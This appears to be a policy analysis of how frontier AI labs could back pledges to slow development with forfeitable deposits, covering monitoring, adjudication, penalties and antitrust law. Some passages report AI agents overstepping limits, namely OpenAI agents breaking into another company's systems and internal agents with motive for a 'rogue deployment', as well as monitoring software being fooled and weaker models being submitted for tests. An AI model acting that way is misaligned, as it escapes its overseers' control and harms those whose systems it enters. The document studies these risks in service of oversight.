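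China also restricts how much money companies can send abroad. A Chinese lab would need official permission to pay a large deposit, and might need it again for each top-up. Some companies, such as Alibaba, already have money outside China, but they are unlikely to pledge it against Beijing's wishes. In practice, the Chinese government would have to approve the contract. The Council on Foreign Relations' *How Trump Should Approach AI Talks With China* considers the government's willingness to make and keep strong commitments on AI safety low. A deposit is useful with such a partner because it doesn't depend on goodwill once it is in place, but the lab would need the government's goodwill to pay it in the first place.

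### Computing power held abroad

In *Demonstrating Restraint*, Patell and Guest (2026) consider how the United States could convince other countries that it would never use powerful AI to threaten their survival. One option they discuss is for it to hand funds, other assets or perhaps computing power to a third party, and lose them if it broke its promise. Patell and Guest call the idea speculative and think the United States is very unlikely to agree to it today. They also identify three problems with it, and labs would face each of them in some form.

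One problem is deciding when to return the deposit. If the holder returns it on a fixed date, an aggressive government can wait until then and attack, just as a lab could prepare to race the day its pledge expired. Patell and Guest suggest housing AI chips in a country that the United States has little control over. Americans could use the chips remotely for as long as the promise lasted, so the chips would never have to come home. If the United States broke its promise, the host country could seize or destroy them.

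A lab could avoid the cost of locking up cash by using chips in a foreign data center as its deposit, because the chips could go on serving customers. But chips lose value as better ones come out, so the lab would have to keep adding more. The host might also try to steal the models running on them, and the lab might use the chips for forbidden research.

Choosing the size of the deposit is also hard. Powerful AI might make a country so rich that it would no longer care about losing a sum that is huge by today's standards. Patell and Guest suggest increasing the deposit as the economy grows, or using something AI cannot make more plentiful, such as prized historical artifacts. For a lab, its own shares are a more practical choice.

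The last problem is that a depositor might steal its money back. A country with powerful AI might do this by force, though the holder could destroy the assets as soon as it noticed an attack. The country would then have to strike the holder and its main target at the same time. A lab has no army but might hack the holder. OpenAI's agents have already broken into another company's systems, so a holder would need very good computer security.

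### Trade instead of a deposit

Governments could do without someone to hold money by threatening to withhold something valuable. In LawAI's *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, Goldstein and Salib (2026) propose that the United States lift its restrictions on selling AI chips to China if both countries agree to slow AI development. They call this trading "throttling" for pacing.

Goldstein and Salib argue that because China has fewer chips, its best hope of catching up is to use AI to find more efficient algorithms. If it agreed to limit that research while the chip restrictions stayed in place, it would be accepting permanent second place. They therefore expect China to refuse any deal that does not give it equal access to chips. They would keep the restrictions until such a deal is made, because the United States can use them to bargain only while they are in force.

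They present access to chips as what China would get in return for a deal, but the threat of losing that access again could also work like a deposit. China would have a lot to lose, and a shortage of chips would directly slow any cheating. How much it would lose depends on how many chips it can make for itself. Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial*, from December 2026, estimates how much more computing power the United States will have than Chinese companies in 2030.

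| China's chip production | US sells China access to computing power | US strictly enforces controls |
|---|---|---|
| Grows slowly | 5 times as much | 17 times as much |
| Grows quickly | 3 times as much | 5 times as much |

The scenarios concern policies adopted now, so they are only a rough guide to the effects of a later cutoff. They suggest that such a cutoff would hurt much less if China's own production grew quickly. Smuggling would weaken the threat further. Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) notes allegations that Malaysia and Singapore have served as grey markets for China, and argues that treating American chips as a permanent chokepoint is outdated.

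The United States can't take back chips that are already in China, so a Chinese lab could stockpile them before breaking its pledge. Rented computing power is better security, because an American cloud company can cut it off the same day.

Even then, trade measures would be a crude substitute for a deposit. If one Chinese lab cheated, the others would lose their chips as well. Washington would also decide for itself whether China had cheated. It might ignore a breach to protect chip sales, or keep the restrictions in place even if China had complied. American labs would have to face a matching penalty, perhaps a cut in China's rare-earth exports.

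Trade measures may be more useful against labs that never sign, since those labs have no deposit to lose. The MIRI Technical Governance Team argues that its proposed international halt to superintelligence development could work without every country if its members controlled advanced chips, the factories that make them and cloud services. The Montreal Protocol's trade restrictions had a similar purpose. Labs cannot impose trade restrictions, so they would have to persuade their governments to.

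## Who could decide that a pledge had been broken?

A bank can hold the labs' deposits without knowing anything about AI, as long as an adjudicator tells it whether a lab has broken its pledge. The adjudicator can only apply the rules the labs wrote, so the labs have to agree on when restraint begins and ends and what counts as a breach.

Restraint can simply begin on a fixed date after enough labs have signed and end on another fixed date. It could instead begin when a model shows a dangerous ability and end when development is safe again, but then the adjudicator would have to judge the models as well as the labs.

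A breach is hard to define. Suppose the labs adopt the 60-day wait that Amodei proposed, during which a lab may not use a newly trained model to build better ones. Labs often keep adjusting a model for months, so the contract has to define when training is finished. It also has to specify whether safety researchers may use the model during the wait, and whether an engineer may ask it for advice about the next training run. If the definition is careless, a lab could comply without slowing down much.

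### What should the pledge limit?

A pledge could limit at least five things, and the easiest to observe is not the most useful.

| What the pledge limits | Who can observe it | How a lab could get around it |
|---|---|---|
| Computing power used to train a model | Data center operators and inspectors with access to records | Split a large training run into several, or find more efficient methods |
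| Share of computing power spent on research | People inside the lab | Label the research as safety work or customer service |
| Release dates | Everyone | Keep using the model internally |
| Scores on capability tests | Whoever runs the tests | Submit a weaker version of the model |
| Use of a new model to build the next one | People inside the lab, mainly from computer logs | Call the model unfinished, or use a near-identical copy |

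Most proposals for international agreements limit training computation, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single steps of arithmetic. Inspectors can count the chips that do this computation, and only a few companies make the most advanced ones. But Scholefield, Martin and Barten (2025), in *International Agreements on AI Safety*, found that the proposed thresholds for oversight ranged from 10²¹ to 10²⁵ FLOP, a ten-thousandfold difference. Researchers also disagree about whether to count only a model's initial training or to include the later work of improving and running it.

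A limit on computation becomes less strict over time because developers learn to train equally capable models with less of it. One proposal that Scholefield and colleagues reviewed would revise the threshold as often as every couple of months. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, would ban training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP and require approval for those above 10²². It would also restrict research on better algorithms, since AI could otherwise keep improving under the ban. The problem is much smaller for a 60-day pledge than for one that lasts years.

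A limit on the share of computing power spent on research has a similar weakness. Gan assumes that a lab's total computing power doubles every six months, so a lab that kept to a fixed share would have four times as much for research after a year. Gan also assumes that this would double the pace of research, so the pledge would not hold it steady. A limit on the amount of computing power would be better. The contract would still have to separate safety research from capability research, but Alaga and Schuett, in *Coordinated pausing*, point out that some safety techniques also make models more capable.

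Release dates are easy to check, but a lab that delays a release by 60 days can spend those days using the model to build its successor. Capability tests are closer to what matters, but *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that the abilities most relevant to AI research are getting harder to measure. Small changes in a test's wording can also change the result considerably. And a lab might not submit its best model. Alaga and Schuett note that the version of GPT-4 that outsiders tested before release differed from the one OpenAI released. An auditor could detect a substitution by taking a digital fingerprint of the model's weights.

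A ban on using new models to build better ones most directly targets what Amodei wants to slow, but it relies most on evidence from inside the lab. Computer logs can show who used a model and when, as long as nobody tampers with them. According to the *Progress Report* (2026) by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, a researcher working inside Anthropic disabled or fooled the software monitoring the company's AI agents, and did so with modest effort.

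The contract should therefore combine this ban with a limit on training computation and a duty to keep records and admit evaluators. Proving that a lab locked out an evaluator is much easier than proving that it misused a model. If a lab forfeits its whole deposit for locking out an evaluator, it gains nothing by hiding evidence that way.

### Why hidden progress makes restraint harder

Fudenberg and Koh model two firms that see each other's progress only after a fixed delay, when an AI model is released. Suppose that safety research can keep up when development runs at half speed, and that the delay is six months. A firm that secretly goes at full speed does six months' work before its rival notices, while the rival, still at half speed, does only three months' work. The rival can then race too, but it is three months' work behind and cannot close the gap.

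This temptation matters most at intermediate levels of risk, where restraint can last only if the delay is below a certain limit. Fudenberg and Koh don't estimate that limit in months. If the risk is high enough, restraint can last with any delay. They find that racing remains an equilibrium whatever the delay, so openness does not guarantee restraint.

They conclude that firms could benefit from committing to reveal their internal progress before release, for example by admitting evaluators from METR. The case for this may be stronger than their model implies, because they assume an AI model poses no risk until release. METR's study of four companies in early 2026 found that AI agents used internally plausibly had the ability and motive to start a small "rogue deployment", in which agents run without human knowledge or permission.

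Close rivals need more monitoring than distant ones. In Gan's model of a pause between two countries, a follower that starts six months behind catches up in 4.4 months instead of 12 if it has as much computing power as the leader. Deterring it then requires about 2.7 times as much monitoring. The leading American labs are rarely more than a few months apart, so annual inspections would be far too infrequent for them.

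### Where could the evidence come from?

Evaluators who work inside the labs are the most promising candidates. Amodei's September plan would give them offices, access badges and company laptops, ABC News reported. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on October 15 that a team from METR had started to receive this kind of access. The team has six members, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026) explained that Anthropic cannot veto the publication of METR's conclusions but can require METR to remove sensitive details.

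METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research, which is close to what an adjudicator would have to determine. Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying the material could help other developers. METR could still share its main conclusions about risk and disclose how far its findings depended on the missing evidence. An adjudicator would need to see all the evidence in private, because a lab could hardly accept losing $65 billion on the basis of a summary.

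Full access does not guarantee a clear answer, either. Much of the evidence that Anthropic removed had several plausible interpretations, and researchers at both organizations were very unsure what to make of it.

OpenAI has given its evaluators less access. On November 16 it signed agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Goodfire and Transluce. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomed the choice of evaluators but argued that the terms fall short of the employee-level access that Altman had promised. Apollo, for example, will have six people inside OpenAI for four months. It cannot publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. An employee's remark might be the first clue that a restraint pledge has been broken, so the pledge should let evaluators take such remarks straight to the adjudicator.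 OpenAI's evaluators will start with alignment and safeguards, and nobody has asked them to check how fast the company is developing new models.

Monitoring chips and data centers would depend less on a lab's cooperation. Nuclear inspectors can measure how enriched uranium is, which helps them tell power plant fuel from weapons material. Ammann and Hastings-Woodhouse (2025), in *Avoiding an AI Arms Race with Assurance Technologies*, explain that AI is harder to inspect because computations leave no physical trace. They propose adding to AI chips a secure processor that would block forbidden computations without revealing the chips' other work. But filling the labs' data centers with such chips would take years, so a pledge signed soon would have to rely on simpler evidence, such as suppliers' bills and electricity use. That evidence could show that a lab had more computing power than it declared,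 but not what the lab used it for.

Scher and colleagues would ban any cluster more powerful than 16 Nvidia H100 chips (about $500,000 worth in 2025) outside monitored facilities. Four companies cannot impose such a rule on everyone else, but they could list all their own data centers and agree that using an unlisted one is a breach.

Employees can provide information that is missing from the bills and logs. A secret training run at a large lab would probably involve dozens of people, and any of them could report it. Since January 2026, California's frontier AI law has protected some employees who report catastrophic risks, but breaking a private pledge would not necessarily count as such a risk. The contract should therefore ban retaliation and release employees from their confidentiality agreements when they talk to the adjudicator. A bounty paid from the forfeited deposit would give them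 another reason to come forward.

Governments could obtain evidence that the labs refuse to hand over. The European Union's AI Act, for example, lets the European Commission demand documents and evaluate models. But these powers are for enforcing the Act, which doesn't limit how fast labs develop AI, and the Commission might not be free to share what it finds with a private adjudicator. An adjudicator should use government evidence when it is available but not depend on it.

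### A scheme for pausing together

The most detailed plan for combining evidence, decisions and restraint is Alaga and Schuett's coordinated pausing scheme from 2023. It responds to danger instead of setting a general speed limit, and has five steps:

1. Developers or outside auditors test frontier models for dangerous abilities, such as helping to design biological weapons.
2. If a model fails the tests, meaning that it proves too dangerous, its developer stops training and deploying that model and similar ones. It also restricts access to similar models already in use and stops publishing related research.
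3. The developer or a third party notifies the other developers, who also pause work on similar models.
4. The developer contains the model, investigates why it failed, and adds safeguards. A third party should probably oversee this work.
5. Developers resume only when they meet a safety threshold. This may be stricter than the threshold that triggered the pause.

Alaga and Schuett describe four versions, which differ mainly in who makes the decisions.

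| Version | Who runs the tests | Who checks that developers pause | Who decides when they resume |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voluntary pausing | Developers or a third party | Nobody, apart from the public and whistleblowers | Each developer |
| Pausing agreement | An outside auditor | The other developers | The developers together |
| Mutual auditor | One auditor for all developers | The same auditor | The same auditor |
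| Required pausing | An outside auditor | A regulator | A regulator |

The pausing agreement is closest to a contract with deposits. Developers who break it pay a penalty, and an independent arbitrator, such as a panel of experts, settles disputes. But Alaga and Schuett prefer the mutual auditor, at least until the law requires developers to pause. A single auditor would apply the same tests and thresholds to every developer, and could reduce the antitrust risk by dealing with each one separately.

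A mutual auditor would also have great power, since a pause could cost each lab billions of dollars. A leading lab might try to trigger a pause to delay its competitors, and a lab that had fallen behind might try to trigger one to catch up. Alaga and Schuett suggest transparent tests and protection for whistleblowers to make such manipulation harder.

If deposits backed the scheme, a lab should forfeit its money for continuing after it was told to pause, but never for failing a test, since that would give it a reason to hide bad results. The labs would also have to decide which models count as "similar" and how dangerous a model must be to require a pause. Alaga and Schuett leave both questions open. If the contract did not settle them, the adjudicator would have to do so during a dispute.

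### How many findings would be wrong?

No adjudicator will be right every time. Suppose one conducts 1,000 reviews, and the lab under review has cheated in 100 of them. If the adjudicator detects 80% of breaches and wrongly blames 10% of honest labs, it will punish 80 guilty labs and 90 innocent ones. The innocent outnumber the guilty because 900 of the 1,000 reviews are of honest labs.

The adjudicator can reduce these mistakes by demanding stronger proof, but then more cheats escape and the deposit must be larger. In the four-lab example, the deposit must be at least 15 divided by the difference between a cheat's chance of forfeiture and an honest lab's. The table applies this formula to four standards of proof, using illustrative detection and error rates.

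| Standard of proof | Breaches detected | Honest labs blamed | Correct findings | Mistaken findings | Deposit needed | Yearly cost to an honest lab |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak | 80% | 10% | 80 | 90 | 21.4 | 5.6 |
| Moderate | 70% | 3% | 70 | 27 | 22.4 | 4.3 |
| Strict | 50% | 1% | 50 | 9 | 30.6 | 5.2 |
| Very strict | 20% | 0.1% | 20 | 1 | 75.4 | 12.1 |

The last column is the average loss from mistaken forfeitures, assuming one review a year, plus the cost of locking up the deposit. That cost is 16% a year if investors expect a return of 20% and the deposit earns 4%.

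Honest labs lose least under the moderate standard. It avoids 70% of the mistakes made under the weak standard and hardly increases the deposit. The very strict standard almost never punishes an innocent lab, but each honest lab loses 12.1 of the 15 it gains from the pledge. The deposit needed to offset a three-month lead rises from about $78 billion under the moderate standard to $261 billion under the very strict one.

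When deterrence works, each finding of a breach is less reliable. If labs cheat in only 10 of the 1,000 reviews, the moderate standard produces 7 correct findings and about 30 mistaken ones. About four in five of the labs punished would be innocent, even though the adjudicator is as careful as before.

A second investigation would help more than a stricter standard. Suppose one team uses the weak standard to decide which labs to investigate, and among those labs a second team confirms 90% of the real breaches and clears 95% of the innocent. Together they detect 72% of breaches and blame only 0.5% of honest labs, so the 1,000 original reviews produce 72 correct findings and about 5 mistaken ones. The deposit needs to be only 21. These figures hold only if the two teams make their mistakes independently, so the second should collect its own evidence instead of rereading the same logs.

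### Who should judge?

| Adjudicator | Main advantage | Main weakness | Who appoints and pays |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arbitration panel | The labs can choose experts and set deadlines | It has little power over people who did not sign the contract | The labs, by contract |
| Evaluator such as METR | It already knows the labs and their models | It would be judging its own evidence | Its own board and donors |
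| Government institute | It may have access to secret intelligence | Its government may want the labs to race | The government |
| Court | It can compel witnesses to testify | It is slow and may lack technical knowledge | The government |
| International body | No single government controls it | Governments would first have to create it | Member countries |

METR is the obvious candidate among evaluators. In early 2026 it studied the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, so four competitors have already given it access. Anthropic says evaluators should not own shares in the company they evaluate or depend on it financially or operationally. Donors fund METR, but it also uses model access provided by AI companies for its evaluations and research.

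Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR is too small and too close to Anthropic to check it effectively. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works in a research center that also hosts some lab staff. Gyges also objects that Anthropic can withdraw METR's authority at any time. Amodei had compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors regulators place inside banks, but a bank cannot remove those supervisors.

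A contract could solve the last problem by making a lab forfeit its deposit if it withdrew an evaluator's access. The social ties would remain, and they are a good reason not to let METR decide whether a lab loses $65 billion. They matter less if METR only gathers evidence and a separate panel tests it.

Government institutes have a more serious conflict of interest. An American institute might overlook a breach that helped the country stay ahead of China, or pursue a lab that had annoyed the president. A British institute would be more neutral among American labs, but its government might still hesitate to offend Washington. Courts are more independent, but appeals could take years, and the labs' deposits would stay locked up until the case ended.

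An international body would suit a pledge that included Chinese labs. Scher and colleagues propose an agreement controlled by a council led by the United States and China. Such a council would reflect who has power over AI, but each government would probably defend its own companies. A panel of arbitrators from other countries could start work much sooner and would have less reason to take sides.

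For a first pledge, an arbitration panel that relies on embedded evaluators for evidence seems the best choice. Parties to an arbitration usually appoint some of the arbitrators themselves. At the Iran-United States Claims Tribunal, for example, each government appointed three of the nine members, and the other three were to be neutral. But if each of four labs appointed one arbitrator, an accused lab would face one sympathetic arbitrator and three chosen by its rivals. To avoid this, a neutral institution could propose ten candidates before the pledge began. Each lab would strike out one, and the institution would draw five of the rest by lot.

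The arbitrators' pay should not depend on what they decide or on whether the labs want to hire them again. Four deposits of $65 billion each would earn about $10.4 billion a year at 4% interest. About 1% of that interest would provide $100 million a year for the panel and its evaluators, and the escrow agent could pay it automatically.

### When the judge declines to punish

A fair and well-informed adjudicator may still be unwilling to impose a huge penalty. The European Union had this problem in 2016, when Spain and Portugal broke its rules on government deficits.

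After the euro crisis, the EU had made fines for breaking these rules harder to block. If finance ministers found that a country in the euro area had not done enough to cut its deficit, the European Commission would recommend a fine, normally 0.2% of the country's annual output. The fine would take effect unless a large majority of ministers voted against it. In July 2016 the ministers found that Spain and Portugal had not done enough to cut their deficits. The normal fine would have been about €2 billion for Spain and more than €300 million for Portugal.

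Both countries asked for leniency, and the rules allowed the Commission to reduce or cancel a fine. Two weeks later it recommended fines of zero, and the ministers agreed in August. Britain had voted to leave the EU in June, and fining two countries still recovering from a deep recession would have been unpopular. Although the EU had made it hard for ministers to stop a fine, the Commission could easily choose not to recommend one.

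A year earlier, however, the EU had fined Spain about €19 million because officials in the region of Valencia had misreported deficit figures. That fine was less than 1% of the one Spain later avoided, and it punished a specific act of misreporting rather than a disappointing economic policy. An adjudicator of AI pledges would probably also find it easier to punish a lab for falsifying its logs than for doing too much research.

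One solution is automatic forfeiture. The contract would fix the penalty in advance, the adjudicator would decide only whether a breach had occurred, and the escrow agent would pay out as soon as it received a finding of breach. The adjudicator could not reduce the penalty out of sympathy or under political pressure.

But an adjudicator who thinks the penalty is far too harsh can still refuse to find a breach. If any breach costs a lab its whole deposit, a lab that exceeds its computing limit by 1% because of an accounting error loses $65 billion. Few arbitrators would find a breach in that case, so the contract would go unenforced, which is what automatic forfeiture was meant to prevent.

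Automatic penalties also leave no chance to correct mistakes. Under the moderate standard, an honest lab has a 3% chance of being wrongly blamed at each review. If the adjudicator reviews four honest labs every quarter, it has a 39% chance of wrongly blaming at least one of them within a year, assuming its mistakes are independent. A single mistaken forfeiture could lead all four labs to leave.

A fixed scale of penalties would avoid the worst of both problems. A lab might lose 1% of its deposit for a late report, a larger share for exceeding its computing limit, and all of it for hiding a data center or locking out an evaluator. The panel would decide which kind of breach had occurred but could not change the penalty. Each penalty would have to exceed what a lab expected to gain from the breach, or labs would treat it as a price, as the German steelmakers did.

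The contract could also allow 30 days for a second team to check the finding. The escrow agent would then pay out unless four of the five arbitrators voted to stop the payment. Unlike the European Commission, the arbitrators would not have to recommend a penalty, so they could not spare a lab by doing nothing.

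## Would such an agreement be lawful and enforceable?

A lab that lost $65 billion for breaking its pledge would almost certainly sue to get the money back. It could argue that the pledge was an illegal agreement among competitors under competition (antitrust) law, or that the deposit was a penalty. US and British courts often refuse to enforce contractual penalties, even when the rest of the contract is valid.

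### Why a joint pause resembles a cartel

Section 1 of the US Sherman Act of 1890 bans every contract, combination or conspiracy "in restraint of trade". Almost any contract restrains somebody's trade, so courts condemn only unreasonable restraints. They judge most agreements under the rule of reason, weighing the benefits for competition against the harm. But some agreements are so reliably harmful that courts call them illegal per se and refuse to hear any justification. These include price fixing and agreements to limit output.

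Felstead (2026) points out in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* that a coordinated pause is a promise among rival companies not to build or sell new products for a while. If a court saw this as a limit on output, the pause would be illegal per se, however dangerous the models were. Its resemblance to the steel cartel of 1926, which also combined limits on production with payments for exceeding them, would count against the companies.

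A court might still choose the rule of reason. *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* notes that courts sometimes do so when they have little experience with a type of arrangement, or when a product could not exist unless competitors cooperated. The Supreme Court gave the second reason in a 1984 case about the National Collegiate Athletic Association's limits on college football broadcasts, because teams cannot play each other without agreeing on rules, but it still ruled against the association.

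The Justice Department can prosecute per se violations as crimes, and individuals can be sentenced to up to ten years in prison. It normally reserves prosecution for secret cartels, so labs that published their contract would have more to fear from their customers, who can sue for three times their losses. If a pause cost 50 million subscribers $5 a month each for two months, the loss would be $500 million and the award would be $1.5 billion. A lab might accept that risk if it was also prepared to put up $65 billion, but business customers could claim much more.

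### From separate decisions to a signed contract

Felstead's analysis follows the four versions of coordinated pausing that Alaga and Schuett described. The legal risk depends mainly on how firmly the labs commit to each other.

| Version | Do the labs agree with each other? | Antitrust risk |
|---|---|---|
| Each lab decides for itself to pause | No | Low |
| The labs sign a pausing agreement | Yes | High, and possibly illegal per se |
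| Each lab signs separately with the same auditor | Arguably | Lower, but still substantial |
| A law requires the pause | No | Little or none |

Felstead calls the result a quagmire. The commitments, verification and penalties that make a pause effective are also proof of an agreement between the competitors and of its terms. An assurance contract with deposits would supply especially clear proof, including signatures and a bank account. Unless a law requires the pause, the legally safest course is for each lab to decide for itself, but in the four-lab example a lab that restrains itself alone ends up with −15.

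Separate contracts with an auditor are easier to defend, especially if the auditor is independent and its tests leave no room for discretion. But such contracts don't protect labs that sign only because their rivals are signing. In the 1990s the retailer Toys "R" Us persuaded toy makers to restrict what they sold to discount warehouse clubs. Several would do so only if their competitors did the same, and the retailer passed assurances between them. In 2000 a federal appeals court upheld a finding that the toy makers had in effect agreed with one another. Their insistence that competitors also take part helped to prove that agreement, and the same condition is the central feature of an assurance contract.

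Without signing anything, a lab could announce that it will wait 60 days once named rivals announce the same. This is risky too, because the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which shares antitrust enforcement with the Justice Department, can act against an invitation to collude even if nobody accepts it. In 2006 it reached a settlement with Valassis, a publisher of newspaper coupons, whose executives had used a call with investors to propose terms for ending a price war.

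### The first lawsuit

Customers have already sued AI companies over an alleged agreement much looser than a contract. On September 18, 2026, six days after Amodei's essay on pacing, four people who pay for AI subscriptions filed a class action in California against Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google. They argue that a coordinated slowdown would make those subscriptions less valuable (Huamani, 2026, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*). They want triple damages and an injunction.

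The complaint relies almost entirely on public statements. The plaintiffs treat Amodei's essay as an offer and the other chief executives' replies as acceptance (Stan, 2026, *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit*). Amodei had written that the government would need to issue a narrow waiver for certain safety conversations, which the plaintiffs cite as evidence that the companies knew the legal risk. They also cite OpenAI's policy chief, Chris Lehane, who confirmed that OpenAI had by then spent several weeks working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind.

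The plaintiffs object only to an agreement among the labs. They accept that each lab may slow down on its own, and that the labs may ask Congress for regulation or an exemption. Their case may well fail for lack of an agreement, because the chief executives never settled on a speed, a starting date or a number of participants. In *Bell Atlantic v. Twombly* (2007), the Supreme Court held that a complaint alleging parallel behavior must also allege facts that suggest an agreement. Plaintiffs suing over a signed restraint pledge could point to the pledge itself.

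### Can safety justify the agreement?

Even under the rule of reason, the labs might not be able to use safety as a defense. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), an engineering association defended an ethics rule that banned its members from competitive bidding. It argued that price competition would lead to poor engineering and endanger the public. The Supreme Court called this "a frontal assault on the basic policy of the Sherman Act". The Act rests on the assumption that competition is good for the public, so a defendant can't win by arguing that competition is too dangerous in its industry. The labs would have to make a very similar argument about racing.

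Felstead sees some merit in the reply that frontier AI is different because the possible harm is catastrophic and would fall largely on people who never bought anything from a lab. A court might therefore be more lenient toward a monitored pause that begins when a model fails a test. A general speed limit on AI development would be harder to defend, because the labs could not point to a specific danger it addressed.

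The labs could also present their pledge as a safety standard, though that label would not make a limit on output legal. Federal law directs courts to apply the rule of reason to standards organizations when they develop standards, and an agreed testing period could give customers a better product. A 60-day wait during which every lab ran the same tests would therefore be easier to defend than one with no testing.

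Antitrust lawyers disagree about how much freedom the labs have to cooperate on safety. Miller argues in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* that they have more room for collective safety work than the debate over a waiver suggests. In the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026), most experts on a panel opposed a special exemption for AI companies that agree to slow down, although many wanted guidance from the antitrust agencies. Several trusted the rule of reason to separate genuine safety work from collusion. One warned that if judges and officials accepted safety as an excuse for less competition, they might soon have to accept many other excuses.

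When Altman said that OpenAI did not need to wait for an exemption, he was talking about beginning the work of giving the public confidence in AI safety. He did not claim that rivals could legally sign a contract to slow down.

### State governments and Europe

A friendly administration in Washington could not fully protect the labs. State attorneys general can sue under federal antitrust law on behalf of their residents, or under their own states' laws, and they do not have to follow the Justice Department's priorities.

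The labs also sell their models in Europe, where Article 101 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union bans agreements that restrict competition. Its list of examples includes agreements to limit or control "technical development", which is what a restraint pledge would do. The European Commission can fine a company up to 10% of its worldwide annual revenue. In 2021 it fined Volkswagen and BMW a total of €875 million because they and Daimler had agreed not to compete in cleaning diesel exhaust better than the law required. Daimler escaped a fine by reporting the cartel.

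The carmakers held back a technology that would have reduced harm, whereas the labs would be holding back one that might cause it. Article 101 allows for such differences. It exempts an agreement that meets four conditions:

- it improves production or distribution, or promotes technical or economic progress;
- consumers get a fair share of the benefit;
- every restriction is necessary to achieve the benefit;
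- the companies still face substantial competition.

The Commission has approved a joint limit on output under these rules before. In a decision published in 2000, it allowed nearly all of Europe's washing machine makers to agree to stop selling their least efficient models. It counted the environmental benefit to society as well as the savings on customers' electricity bills. The labs could make a similar argument about a lower risk of disaster, but that benefit is much harder to measure than electricity savings. The Commission may also be unsympathetic, judging by the Law360 headline *EU Antitrust Chief Says AI Competition Mitigates Risk*.

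If a pledge violates Article 101 without qualifying for the exemption, it is automatically void. American courts also generally refuse to enforce illegal agreements. A lab that broke its pledge would then have a strong reason to prove that the pledge was a cartel, even though the lab had been a member.

### Why courts refuse to enforce penalties

In common-law countries such as the United States and Britain, the usual remedy for a broken contract is compensation. A company may break a contract if it is willing to pay for the losses it causes, and courts are reluctant to let the parties punish each other beyond compensation. The parties can agree in advance on the amount, which American lawyers call liquidated damages. But if the amount is too high, a court will treat it as a penalty and award only the actual loss.

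American courts usually ask whether the sum owed for a breach is reasonable in light of the loss the parties expected or the breach caused. They allow more leeway when the loss is hard to prove, as the loss from a rival's head start in AI would be.

This test would limit the deposit in the four-lab example. A lab that cheats costs each of its three rivals 10, so compensation would be 30. The deposit needed to deter cheating depends on the adjudicator's standard of proof.

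| Standard of proof | Deposit needed | Share of the rivals' loss of 30 |
|---|---|---|
| Weak | 21.4 | 71% |
| Moderate | 22.4 | 75% |
| Strict | 30.6 | 102% |
| Very strict | 75.4 | 251% |

A deposit of 22.4 should pass easily, and one of 30.6 probably would. But a deposit of 75.4 looks like a penalty, because it is that large only to make up for undetected breaches. Better detection therefore allows a smaller deposit that is easier to defend in court.

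The dollar figures give a similar result. In Gan's model, labs compete for a fixed prize, so if one cheats and gains $52 billion from a three-month lead, its rivals lose the same amount. A deposit of $65 billion, which assumes an 80% chance of forfeiture, is only a quarter more than that loss, and the rivals could add the cost of the extra danger to their loss. If the chance of forfeiture were 50%, the deposit would have to be $103 billion, about twice the loss.

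Courts are also suspicious of contracts that demand the same sum for trivial and serious breaches. Scaling penalties to the seriousness of the breach, with full forfeiture only for the worst, would help.

### The wider British test

The UK Supreme Court replaced a similar test in *Cavendish Square Holding v Makdessi* (2015). Talal El Makdessi had sold control of an advertising business and promised not to compete with it. If he broke the promise, he would lose the remaining installments of the price and could be required to sell his other shares cheaply. The court upheld both terms, even though they did not depend on how much the buyer had lost.

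The court's test is whether the consequence of a breach is "out of all proportion to any legitimate interest" in having the contract performed. That interest can go beyond compensation. In a case decided at the same time, the court upheld an £85 charge against a driver for overstaying in a free parking lot. The operator had lost nothing, but it had a legitimate interest in keeping spaces free for other shoppers. The judges also presumed that companies with similar bargaining power and good lawyers can judge for themselves which terms are fair.

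This test suits a restraint pledge much better than the American test does. The other labs would have a legitimate interest in preventing a race, so a court could consider what it takes to deter a race as well as what each rival lost. Labs could choose English law and London arbitration for their contract, but that would not exempt them from American antitrust law, and an American court could still refuse to enforce an award it considered contrary to public policy.

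### Does it matter that the lab has already paid?

It matters a great deal in practice, because the lab that broke its pledge, and not its rivals, would have to go to court.

The legal difference is smaller. American courts generally apply the same test of reasonableness to money already paid. English law traditionally lets a seller keep a deposit that exceeds the loss, provided the deposit is reasonable. In *Workers Trust v Dojap* (1993), a buyer of land in Jamaica paid a 25% deposit and then missed the deadline for paying the rest. The Privy Council in London, Jamaica's highest court of appeal, held that the usual 10% would have been reasonable. It ordered the seller to return the deposit, less any actual loss. There is no customary deposit for AI restraint, so a judge would have nothing similar to compare $65 billion with.

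Labs could try to avoid the penalty rule by describing the payment differently. Each lab might pay a fee into a fund, which would pay a reward to every lab that completed the pledge. A lab that cheated would then fail to earn a reward instead of forfeiting a deposit. The UK Supreme Court accepted in *Cavendish* that the penalty rule applies only to the consequences of a breach, not to payments that depend on some other condition. But judges consider a clause's effect as well as its wording, and a "reward" equal to what the lab had paid in would closely resemble a refundable deposit.

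### Does harm to the public count?

A breach could endanger people who never signed the contract, and their losses might be far greater than the labs'. American courts, however, normally consider the loss to the contract's other parties. Paying forfeited deposits into a public fund best discourages false accusations and deals between a cheat and its rivals, but the fund would have lost nothing from the breach, so the payment would look more like a punishment than compensation.

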